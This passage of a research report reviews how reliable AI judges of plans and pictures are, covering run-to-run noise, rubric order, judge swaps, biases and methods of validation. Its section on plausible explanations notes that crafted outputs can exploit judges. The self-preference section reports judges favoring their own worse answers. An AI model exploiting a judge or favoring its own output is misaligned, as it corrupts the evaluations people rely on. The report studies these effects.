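*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared models' repeated judgments with human ones. Each model judged three times whether summaries were factually consistent with their articles, and three times which of two chatbot conversations was better. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The accuracy columns cover the summaries and give the "consistent" and "inconsistent" labels equal weight.

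| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, chatbots | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on the chatbots in all three runs only 61.3 percent of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but the loss is at most 0.7 points compared with a single sampled run. The difference between one verdict and a majority of three is larger. Turning off sampling makes both correct and incorrect results easier to reproduce.

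Older and more specialized judges were also inconsistent. In tests by Stureborg and colleagues, repeated ratings of news summaries by the 2023 version of GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.587, compared with 0.659 between human raters. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings per response from twelve judges, including three models trained for judging, and also found the ratings inconsistent.

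The best temperature may depend on whether the judge writes anything before the score. When Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten answers from GPT-3.5, raising the temperature steadily worsened score-only answers. When the model wrote its reasoning first, agreement with people improved up to a temperature of about 0.5, perhaps because the ten lines of reasoning differed more and their mistakes partly canceled out. CA-Score's descriptions might benefit too, although describing a picture differs from reasoning about a summary.

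### Rewording and reordering the prompt

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' scores change when a rubric's order or labels change but its meaning doesn't. Their standard prompt lists five descriptions from score 1 to score 5. They reversed the list, shuffled it, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, all at a temperature of 0. The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human ratings.

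| Judge | Reversed | Shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most of the score changes were small. For GPT-4o with a reversed list, the change averaged 0.29 grades over all answers, or about 7 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Across all five judges and four format changes, the rank correlation with human judgments shifted by at most about 0.03, in either direction. Someone who looked only at correlations would miss that 17 to 46 percent of individual scores changed, depending on the judge and the format. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) also distinguishes agreement with outside judgments from sensitivity to the scoring prompt.

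The experiment lacks an important control, a second run of the unchanged prompt. The judges wrote feedback before each score, so even at a temperature of 0, a rounding difference early in the feedback could have led to a different score. Some of the changes in the table may therefore be unrelated to the rubric's layout. Li and colleagues recommend trying reversed lists or letters, but the small gains differed from judge to judge, so nobody can know in advance which format will help a new judge.

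Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, isolated the effect of position more carefully by giving each judge the same item with ten different orders of a five-point rubric, arranged so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge that went only by the descriptions would pick each position 20 percent of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. The larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

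This matters for MMPlanner's rubrics, which both list scores from 100 down to 20. A judge that favors the first option would tend to score higher, and one that favors the last would tend to score lower, so two judges could differ in strictness partly because of the order of the list. Scoring a small set of pictures with the list in both orders would reveal any such effect.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, changing only the rubric order changed the top-ranked answer on 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the judge and the test set. Many of those answers may have been close in quality, in which case choosing a different one made little difference.

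Averaging scores over different orders helps more than repeating one order. The average over ten varied orders agreed with human scores significantly better than ten runs of the standard order did in 8 of 12 comparisons, and never significantly worse. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and for the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement. But the default temperature was 0, so ten runs of the standard order gave nearly the same score each time. The gain therefore comes both from removing position bias and from averaging scores that differ.

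Order also matters when a judge gives several scores in one answer. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the coherence and consistency of summaries together, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 in the human ratings. GPT-4's first score evidently influenced the next one. In a related test, GPT-3.5's agreement with experts on coherence fell from 0.400 when it rated coherence first to 0.368 when it rated it last. Scoring each quality in a separate prompt avoids this but requires more calls.

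Some additions to a prompt should change the scores, because they give the judge new information. When Li and colleagues added a reference answer worth full marks, 35 to 49 percent of scores changed, and agreement with people generally improved. But their study began with a case in which they added one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt for judging a financial assistant and saw unwanted shifts in the scores of unrelated answers.

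### Changing the judge

Tabassum and colleagues had MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA each score the pictures from four systems. They report two different sets of MiniGPT-4 averages for WikiPlan, one in the main results and another in the table that compares the judges.

| Source of the pictures | Recipes, MiniGPT-4 | Recipes, LLaVA | WikiPlan, MiniGPT-4 (judge comparison) | WikiPlan, MiniGPT-4 (main results) | WikiPlan, LLaVA |
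|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief step titles | 71.47 | 55.65 | 70.81 | 61.61 | 54.51 |
| GPT-3.5 plans | 72.24 | 56.42 | 71.49 | 63.18 | 55.52 |
| TIP | 70.08 | 54.49 | 67.68 | 63.30 | 55.76 |
| MMPlanner | 77.07 | 63.10 | 77.44 | 69.23 | 62.59 |

On recipes, LLaVA's averages are lower than MiniGPT-4's by 15.8, 15.8, 15.6 and 14.0 points. A shift this even looks like a difference in strictness. One way to write a single score is

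$$s_{ijr} = q_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of picture *i*, $b_j$ is judge *j*'s general leniency, $c_{ij}$ is that judge's error specific to that picture, and $e_{ijr}$ is the random error on run *r*. Comparing two systems with the same judge cancels $b_j$. Averaging repeated runs shrinks $e_{ijr}$ but not $c_{ij}$. Averaging over many pictures shrinks both, unless the judge's errors favor one system's pictures.

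MMPlanner's lead passes this test. MMPlanner ranks first in every column, 5 to 7 points ahead of the runner-up, although its average ranges from 63 to 77.

The order of the other systems is less certain. In the judge comparison, TIP rises from last place on WikiPlan with MiniGPT-4 to second with LLaVA. In the main results, however, MiniGPT-4 ranks all four systems in the same order as LLaVA, with TIP second. The judge comparison's three lowest MiniGPT-4 averages for WikiPlan are also identical to the recipe averages in the main results, which suggests a copying error, so TIP's apparent rise may have nothing to do with the judges. Either way, where TIP is second, it leads the GPT-3.5 plans by at most 0.24 points, which is too little to call it better.

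Rank alone can hide large differences between judges' scores, as the T-PlanScore results show. Both judges put the four systems in the same order on both datasets, with MMPlanner first and TIP second. On WikiPlan, however, MMPlanner leads TIP by 1.43 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge and by only 0.03 with the other judge.

Agreement between judges can also come from errors they share. In the Thai bar exam study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, three answers reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law, and the grading rules didn't cover that case. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 judge models, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. Swapping judges or averaging all 26 would have hidden that a qualified person read the rules differently. These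 are only three answers, but plan rubrics have similar gaps. T-PlanScore doesn't define a score for a complete recipe in the wrong order, and several judges might fill that gap in the same way without being right.

A comparison between systems is most likely to hold under a different judge when it covers many items, uses one judge and one prompt for all the systems, and shows a gap of several points. MMPlanner's lead in CA-Score meets those conditions. A fixed pass mark is much less likely to hold. With a cutoff of 70, MMPlanner's average recipe picture would pass with MiniGPT-4 and fail with LLaVA. Comparisons across papers are also unreliable when the judges differ. A new system that scored 70 with LLaVA would look worse than MMPlanner's published 77, but it would be 7 points ahead of MMPlanner's own LLaVA score.

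## Which features other than quality raise or lower the score?

A bias is a systematic shift in a judge's scores caused by something the rubric doesn't ask about, such as an answer's length or its author. Bias is hard to detect in ordinary scores. If a judge gives longer recipes higher scores, it may be rewarding length, or the longer recipes may include steps that the shorter ones leave out.

A controlled test separates these explanations by changing one feature and keeping quality fixed. For length, someone could take *n* recipes and write a wordier version of each, with the same steps, amounts and temperatures. If $x_i$ is an original recipe and $x_i'$ its wordier version, the bias is the average change in score:

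$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(x_i') - s(x_i)\big)$$

A result of 4 on a 0 to 100 scale would mean that wordiness alone raises the score by 4 points. Keeping quality fixed is difficult, since a wordier recipe may also be clearer, but people can rate both versions to check that quality hasn't changed. Scoring the unchanged recipes twice would show how much of the change in score is random.

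### Leniency and partial credit

In the tests by Huang and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 was most lenient on texts about position, such as "a girl on the left of a horse". On these texts, people gave six image generators average scores of 31 to 46 out of 100, while MiniGPT-4 gave them 82 to 84. The table shows scores averaged across the six generators for four kinds of text.

| Kind of text | People, as published | People, rescaled | MiniGPT-4 | ShareGPT4V | GPT-4V |
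|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 37 | 22 | 83 | 71 | 42 |
| Depth | 52 | 39 | 83 | 71 | 33 |
| Number | 54 | 43 | 84 | 77 | 42 |
| Interactions | 95 | 93 | 82 | 75 | 76 |

People rated the pictures from 1 to 5, and Huang and colleagues divided the ratings by 5, so a picture with the lowest rating still scored 20 out of 100. The rescaled column converts a rating of 1 to 0 and a rating of 5 to 100, which is closer to the scale the judges used. Rescaling increases MiniGPT-4's gap for position from 46 points to about 61.

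MiniGPT-4 gave an average score of about 83 whatever the kind of text, so it overrated bad pictures and underrated good ones. Leniency alone doesn't explain these scores, because it scored pictures of interactions lower than people did. Subtracting a fixed number of points would correct the overrating but worsen the underrating.

The rubric may also allow higher scores than the human raters gave. For position, it sets a score of 60 for a picture whose layout is "not aligned properly with the text", which can include one with a horse and a girl on the wrong sides. People probably gave many such pictures a 1 or a 2. But that difference can't explain an average of 83, which is above the anchor for a layout that basically matches.

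A judge can also give full credit for a criterion that is only partly met. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested which values AI agents follow when two conflict. For each rubric item, the judge gave 0 for no support, 1 for partial support and 2 for clear support. Three psychologists scored 100 of the same runs. The judge's score matched the human score on 91.8 percent of 1,080 items, and the most common disagreement was the judge giving a 2 where the human score was 1.

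The effect on the total is small, since the average score would have risen by only about 4 points out of 100 even if every disagreement had been of this kind. Some of the effect may come from the instructions, because the psychologists had to choose the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous, and the judge's published prompt has no such rule.

Some judges are stricter than people. *VeriWeb* (2025), a test of long web searches, compared a judge's scores with people's on 50 answers, using a scale from 0 to 10. The correlation was 0.92, but the judge scored medium-quality answers somewhat lower than people did. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 often gave news summaries low scores for factual consistency, although experts rated most of them 4 or 5 out of 5. The direction of the error therefore has to be measured for each judge and task.

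### Length and detail

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a judge that seems to prefer length may in fact prefer detail. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, measured the two preferences separately. Their judges were given an image, a question about it and two answers, and chose the better answer, which people had already marked.

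To measure length bias, Zou and colleagues compared the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one was. They measured what they call informativeness bias in the same way:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative answer is better}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less informative answer is better}}$$

GPT-4o, which did not see the image, decided which answer was more informative (richer in explanation, facts or context). A judge without this bias would score close to 0. The table shows the bias in percentage points on one of the two test sets, before and after the researchers made the answers equally long.

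| Judge | Original answers | Equal length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Equalizing length removed between 17 and 39 percent of the bias, so most of the bias came from something other than length. Telling a judge to ignore length would probably leave much of it in place.

Length bias also differs between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of four judges but not in the fourth, Skywork, and suggests that differences in training may explain this.

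A preference for detail is sometimes justified. "Bake at 375°F until golden, about 30 minutes" is a better instruction than "bake the bread", and could reasonably score higher under T-PlanScore's rubric. The preference becomes a bias when the extra detail is irrelevant or false.

### When text outweighs the picture

In one example from Zou and colleagues, a judge model compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a picture. One answer correctly said that the name wasn't visible. The other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge preferred the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly answered that the picture didn't show the name.

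People preferred the less informative answer in 32 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4o was right on 66.5 percent of all pairs. Given its bias of 59 points, that works out to an accuracy of about 85 percent when people preferred the more informative answer and 26 percent when they preferred the less informative one, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

It is clearer that the bias exists than how large it is. GPT-4o both labeled the answers and acted as a judge, so its own preferences may have shaped the groups on which it did badly. But the other judges didn't label the answers, and they showed large biases too. Zou and colleagues also treat every human choice as correct. If people sometimes chose the shorter answer by mistake, those pairs would make every judge look biased.

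Zou and colleagues also had the judges compare the answers again without the images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5 to 65.5 percent on one test set and from 61.1 to 57.9 percent on the other. Across six judges, including the images raised accuracy by at most about 4 points, and in two cases accuracy was slightly higher without them.

The judges may still have made some use of the images. On the first test set, a judge could do well from the text alone, because always picking the more informative answer would have been right 68 percent of the time, more often than any of the six judges. The images also helped more on the pairs where the more informative answer was wrong.

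CA-Score is less exposed to this problem, because a judge with only the recipe step would have no picture to evaluate. But its prompt also contains the goal, the expected state of the objects and the judge's own description. Any of these could lead the judge to treat the mixture as crumbly regardless of what the picture shows. Editing only the description would test whether it has this effect.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which the researchers added a plausible explanation of the answer and kept the image, question and answer the same. The judgments shifted about as much on average for an ordinary explanation as for one written to persuade. The controls suggest that the shift depends on the explanation supporting the particular answer and isn't just a response to more text.

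Such an explanation could have two effects. It could make the judge accept more answers of every kind, or make it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study separates them with signal detection theory. In its standard form, *H* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, *F* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve:

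$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

*d*′ measures how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, and *c* measures how strict it is. Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, so that *d*′ is 1.68 and *c* is 0. If explanations raise these shares to 93 and 43 percent, *d*′ is still about 1.65 but *c* drops to −0.65, which means the judge has become more lenient and is otherwise about as capable. If the shares are instead 80 and 43 percent, *d*′ falls to 1.02, because the explanations have helped only the wrong answers.

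A stricter cutoff could largely undo the first kind of change but not the second. In either case, a well-written wrong answer can get a score it doesn't deserve, and people can craft outputs to exploit this.

There is much less evidence on whether judges score attractive pictures as more faithful to the text. In Khan and colleagues' tests, judges often changed their scores after harmless edits, and detected clashing styles and cluttered scenes more easily than violations of physics. This suggests that appearance can influence an alignment score, but the edits didn't isolate attractiveness. A direct test would use two pictures with the same butter and the same missing flour, one with soft light and a tidy kitchen and the other with dull light and a plain table. CA-Score should give both the same score, because its rubric covers only the action and the state of the objects.

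### Does a judge favor its own output?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output. The simplest measure is the gap between the scores a judge gives its own answers and those it gives other models' answers, though a strong model may deserve the higher score. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality.

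With pointwise scores, general leniency has to be removed as well. Suppose a judge gives its own plans an average of 88 and other models' plans 80, while people give them 82 and 78:

$$(88 - 82) - (80 - 78) = 4$$

The judge scores its own plans 8 points higher than other plans. Four of those points reflect a real difference in quality, and the other 4 come from the judge favoring its own plans. The judge also scores all plans 2 points too high.

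Self-preference varies widely between models and can be negative. *UDA* (2025) compared answers to the difficult user requests in Arena-Hard and found that some models rated their own answers up to 90 percent higher than other judges did, while others rated theirs up to 38 percent lower.

A judge that prefers its own output to better human work may be rewarding a feature such as detail rather than favoring itself. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does itself, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In an earlier round of these tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that was crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. If Fable judged the two charts and chose its own, it might be showing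 favoritism, or it might prefer the more detailed chart regardless of who made it.

To show favoritism, a judge has to prefer its own inferior work more than it prefers equally inferior work by another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ran this test by repeating four earlier studies. They selected questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the competitor:

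$$\text{excess} = P(\text{votes for own worse answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's worse answer})$$

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

| Judge | Votes for own worse answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
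| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model was guessing, which makes it look the most biased in the first column. A judge that picks at random will pick its own worse answer half the time, and anyone else's worse answer just as often. The larger models made fewer of these mistakes, but a greater share of their mistakes depended on whose answer it was. For the 32B model, that share was about half.

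Even the excess may not be entirely favoritism. The control matches answers only by whether they lost, so the 32B model's losing answers may have been closer to winning than the other models' were. On AlpacaEval, three other models, rather than people, also judged which answer was worse. About half of the earlier findings across all the experiments remained statistically significant, so the control weakens the case for self-preference but doesn't eliminate it.

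Results for rubric scores are similar. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored their own and one another's selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap in favor of its own, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. No criterion showed significant self-preference once the analysis accounted for quality and for differences between judges. The judges still differed considerably, so the average result doesn't rule out self-preference in individual judges.

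A judge may also favor related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found a preference for models of the same family in rubric-based scoring, and other work that found judges favored models that behave like them. This could affect T-PlanScore if the second plan judge was LLaVA-1.5-13B, as the MMPlanner paper's text says, because LLaVA-1.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, writes MMPlanner's steps. The other judge, GPT-3.5, showed no obvious favoritism, since it scored MMPlanner's recipes slightly above its own, but without human ratings nobody can tell what the gap should have been.

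### Familiar text

One likely cause of self-preference is that a model finds its own writing predictable. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens.

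Stureborg and colleagues grouped news summaries by the rating GPT-4 or human experts had given them, and calculated the average perplexity of each group with an older OpenAI model. These are their results for coherence, along with the perplexity of the original articles:

| Rating | Summaries, GPT-4 | Summaries, experts | Articles, GPT-4 | Articles, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
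| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Experts also gave slightly higher ratings to predictable summaries, perhaps because clear writing tends to be predictable. The relation was much stronger for GPT-4. Unlike the experts' ratings, GPT-4's also rose with the predictability of the articles, which it wasn't supposed to rate.

The summaries differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test. It suggests that a judge of plans might underrate a good recipe with unusual wording or an unfamiliar method. Someone could test this by rewriting recipes in a plainer or more regional style without changing the steps.

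### Order and carry-over

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having GPT-3.5 answer the same 80 questions twice, so that the two answers to each question were similar in quality. The judges then compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65 percent of pairs. It favored the first answer in 30 percent and the second in 5 percent.

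With such a judge, a system would win 25 percentage points more often if its answer always came first than if it always came second. That is close to the worst case, because order has the most influence when neither answer is clearly better. The direction of the bias varies, and *UDA* notes that some judges prefer the last option. Pointwise scoring avoids this bias because the judge sees only one answer, although the order of the rubric's anchors can still affect the score.

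Carry-over is a different kind of order effect, in which the score for one criterion influences the score for the next. This happened when GPT-4 rated the coherence and consistency of summaries together. Its scores for the two criteria were far more closely correlated than the experts' scores were, but that comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency and a narrow range lowers a correlation.

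In the better-controlled test by Stureborg and colleagues, which changed only the position of coherence among four criteria, GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts fell by at most about a tenth. T-PlanScore and CA-Score each produce a single score, so there is no earlier score to influence it. The problem would appear if the judge also had to give separate scores for completeness, order and clarity in the same answer.

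### Single scores and comparisons

Some of these biases depend on how the judge is used:

| Bias | A single 0 to 100 score | A choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Yes | Cancels if it is equal for both |
| Length and detail | Probably, but the measurements above used pairs | Yes |
| Plausible explanations | Yes | Probably |
| Own or related output | Possible, but rubric tests conflict | Yes, though less than raw figures suggest |
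| Familiar text | Yes, on a 1 to 5 scale | Probably |
| Order of the answers | No | Yes |
| Carry-over | Only with several scores in one answer | Only with several criteria in one answer |

The size of a bias in comparisons can't be converted directly into points on a scale, because the effect of a given number of points depends on the judge's random error and its task. Suppose two recipes are equally good and a judge adds 2 points for the longer one. If they score 82 and 80 and the cutoff is 70, both pass and the bias makes no difference. If the judge has to pick one and its scores have no random error, the longer recipe always wins. With a random error of 7.3 points in each score, about what GPT-4V showed in repeated runs, the longer recipe would win 58 percent of the time.

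## How can a judge be checked and corrected before its scores are used?

A judge's errors depend on the model, the prompt and the material, so results published for one judge don't reliably predict how another will perform. Anyone who wants to rely on T-PlanScore or CA-Score should first compare its scores with human scores on the plans or pictures in question. Adjusting the scores arithmetically can correct some of the errors this reveals, but others require a different prompt, rubric or model.

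### Testing the judge on its own task

The right test depends on what the scores are for:

| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Whether the judge and people put the systems in the same order, and by how much |
| Filtering single outputs | How often the judge and people make the same pass or fail decision |
| Reporting a level, such as "these plans average 82" | The average gap between the judge's scores and people's |

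People then rate a random sample of the outputs that the judge will score, including some from every system. A few deliberately bad outputs help test the bottom of the scale, but they belong in a separate set because they would distort the averages.

Part of the sample should be reserved for developing the prompt, because a prompt refined on the test items can fit them well and fail on new ones. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) had six models score answers about hiring teachers. They used a quarter of the answers to refine the prompts and measured agreement with human scorers on the rest.

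The rest of the sample has to be large enough to give a reliable figure. Rubin and Grissom found that 6 to 15 percent of the short written answers, or roughly 8 to 21 of them, gave an ICC within 10 percent of its value on the full test set. But they averaged over 50 random draws of each size, and that average can be accurate even when most of the draws are far off. By the same rough method as for CA-Score's 30 pictures, an ICC of 0.8 has a 95 percent interval of 0.55 to 0.92 with 20 items and 0.72 to 0.86 with 100.

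A check should measure the judge's agreement with people within each system as well as across all of them. Suppose people give three pictures from one system 90, 80 and 70, and three from another 40, 30 and 20. The judge gives the first three 80, 90 and 80, and the others 50, 60 and 50. The ordinary correlation over all six pictures is 0.91, but within each system it is 0. The judge's scores show which system is better, but they don't help in choosing the best picture from either one.

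Damage tests, in which the judge scores deliberately damaged plans such as the shuffled and shortened ones used for T-PlanScore, cover errors that a random sample may not contain. These tests are more realistic when each damaged plan has only one error. They also require scoring the undamaged plans a second time as a control.

If the judge passes, its model version, rubric, temperature and rule for extracting the score should stay fixed. If any of them changes, the judge needs to be checked again. Having the judge rescore part of the human-rated sample from time to time can reveal an unannounced model update by the provider.

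### Can the judge replace a human rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with individual raters, since people also disagree with one another. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's ratings or that person's are closer to those of the remaining raters.

Suppose three people score a picture 60, 70 and 80, and the judge scores it 72. For each person, the table shows the root mean square distance of that person's score and the judge's score from the other two people's scores.

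| Person left out | Judge's distance from the others | That person's distance from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Gave 60 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| Gave 70 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Gave 80 | 8.6 | 15.8 |

The judge does better than two of the three raters on this picture. The full test repeats the comparison on 50 to 100 items with at least three raters. The judge also gets an allowance for being cheaper, which is larger when the raters are experts. It passes if, after this allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the raters.

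Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, none passed on the SummEval summaries or the MT-Bench answers. When four scored examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on SummEval, probably because the examples showed them how people used the scale.

This test requires the same people to rate many of the same items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. Their test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the two panels. By default, disagreement may rise by up to a tenth:

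$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} + 0.1\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{people}}) > \alpha_{\text{people}}$$

If people agree at 0.60, agreement in the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. Some models couldn't handle every kind of data, which left 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The judges passed in 71 of these with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt.

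The results on Flickr8k-Expert, where people rate how well captions match photographs, are the most relevant to CA-Score. None of the ten judges passed with the standard prompt. Agreement among people was 0.87, so the mixed panel had to exceed about 0.857 to pass, and the best judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 0.85. Such a small shortfall may not matter for comparing systems.

One dataset of simple images had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use them to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

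Passing either test shows that a judge is about as good as one typical rater, which is a lower standard than matching the average of several raters.

### What to do when people disagree

Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when agreement among the human raters (alpha) is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha was below 0.1.

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If people rated carelessly, more raters or better training will help. If the rubric has a gap, it needs to be revised. T-PlanScore, for example, has no score for a complete recipe in random order.

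Some disagreement remains even with careful raters and a clear rubric. On a 0 to 100 scale, a person may think that both 60 and 80 are reasonable for a picture of half-mixed flour, but the form accepts only one number. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate and propose asking people for every rating they consider reasonable. If a person answered 60 to 80, a judge's score of 75 would count as acceptable to that person.

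Guerdan and colleagues' main example uses online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They compared five models by how often each made the same filtering decision as people. Each person had given only one rating per comment, so the researchers had to assume how many people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often the chosen judge's decisions matched people's under different assumptions.

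| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by majority-vote agreement | Judge chosen by error on all reasonable ratings | Best available judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% | 66% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports that the usual approach can choose a judge that performs 34 percent worse. This matches the 30 percent row, where 55 is about 34 percent below 84. But at 20 percent or less, the usual approach chose the best judge and the alternative did much worse. Nobody measured the true share, so the example supports asking people about it more than it supports either statistic. It also supports choosing a judge by the decision it will make.

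In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement statistic did. Adding a "maybe" option for cases where both yes and no are reasonable helped about as much as collecting two extra ratings per item.

A single overall test can hide disagreement between groups of raters. If most raters are home cooks, a judge whose scores match theirs could pass even if professional bakers would reject those scores. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group in such cases.

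### Rescaling the scores

If a judge is lenient or uses only part of the scale, a formula fitted to human ratings can convert its scores. In the earlier example with five images, the judge gave 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 where people gave 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A straight line restores the human scores exactly:

$$\text{human score} = 4 \times \text{judge score} - 260$$

The example works perfectly because the judge's scores contain no random error, which the formula would multiply by four. If the scores varied by 7 points from run to run, about as much as GPT-4V's did, the converted scores would vary by 28 points. An image that deserves 60 would often get 32 or 88. Giving every image a 60 would be about as accurate, since the five human scores also have a standard deviation of 28.

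A line fitted to the noisy scores would be flatter. The variance of the judge's scores without noise is 50, and the noise adds 49, so the best slope falls from 4 to

$$4 \times \frac{50}{50 + 49} \approx 2.0$$

The typical error is then about 20 points instead of 28, but the scores are partly compressed again. The image that deserves 20 gets about 40 on average, and the one that deserves 100 gets about 80. Averaging several runs before fitting the line reduces the noise and allows a steeper slope.

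Rescaling a judge's scores with a rising line or curve can't correct their order. If the judge wrongly scores a picture of plain butter above one of crumbly dough, the butter will still score higher after conversion. Using a single formula for two systems also can't remove a bias that favors one of them, because equal scores convert to the same value regardless of which system they belong to. Adding a conformal interval can show how uncertain each converted score is.

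### Correcting an average

An average is easier to correct than individual scores. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 plans an average of 82. People rate a random 100 of these plans and give them an average of 65, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 80. The judge is therefore about 15 points too lenient, and the corrected average for all 1,000 plans is 67:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - j_i) = 82 + (65 - 80) = 67$$

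Here $j_i$ is the judge's score for plan *i*, $h_i$ is the human score, *N* is 1,000 and *n* is 100. The result is slightly higher than the human average of 65 because the judge's average score was a little lower for the sample than for the full set.

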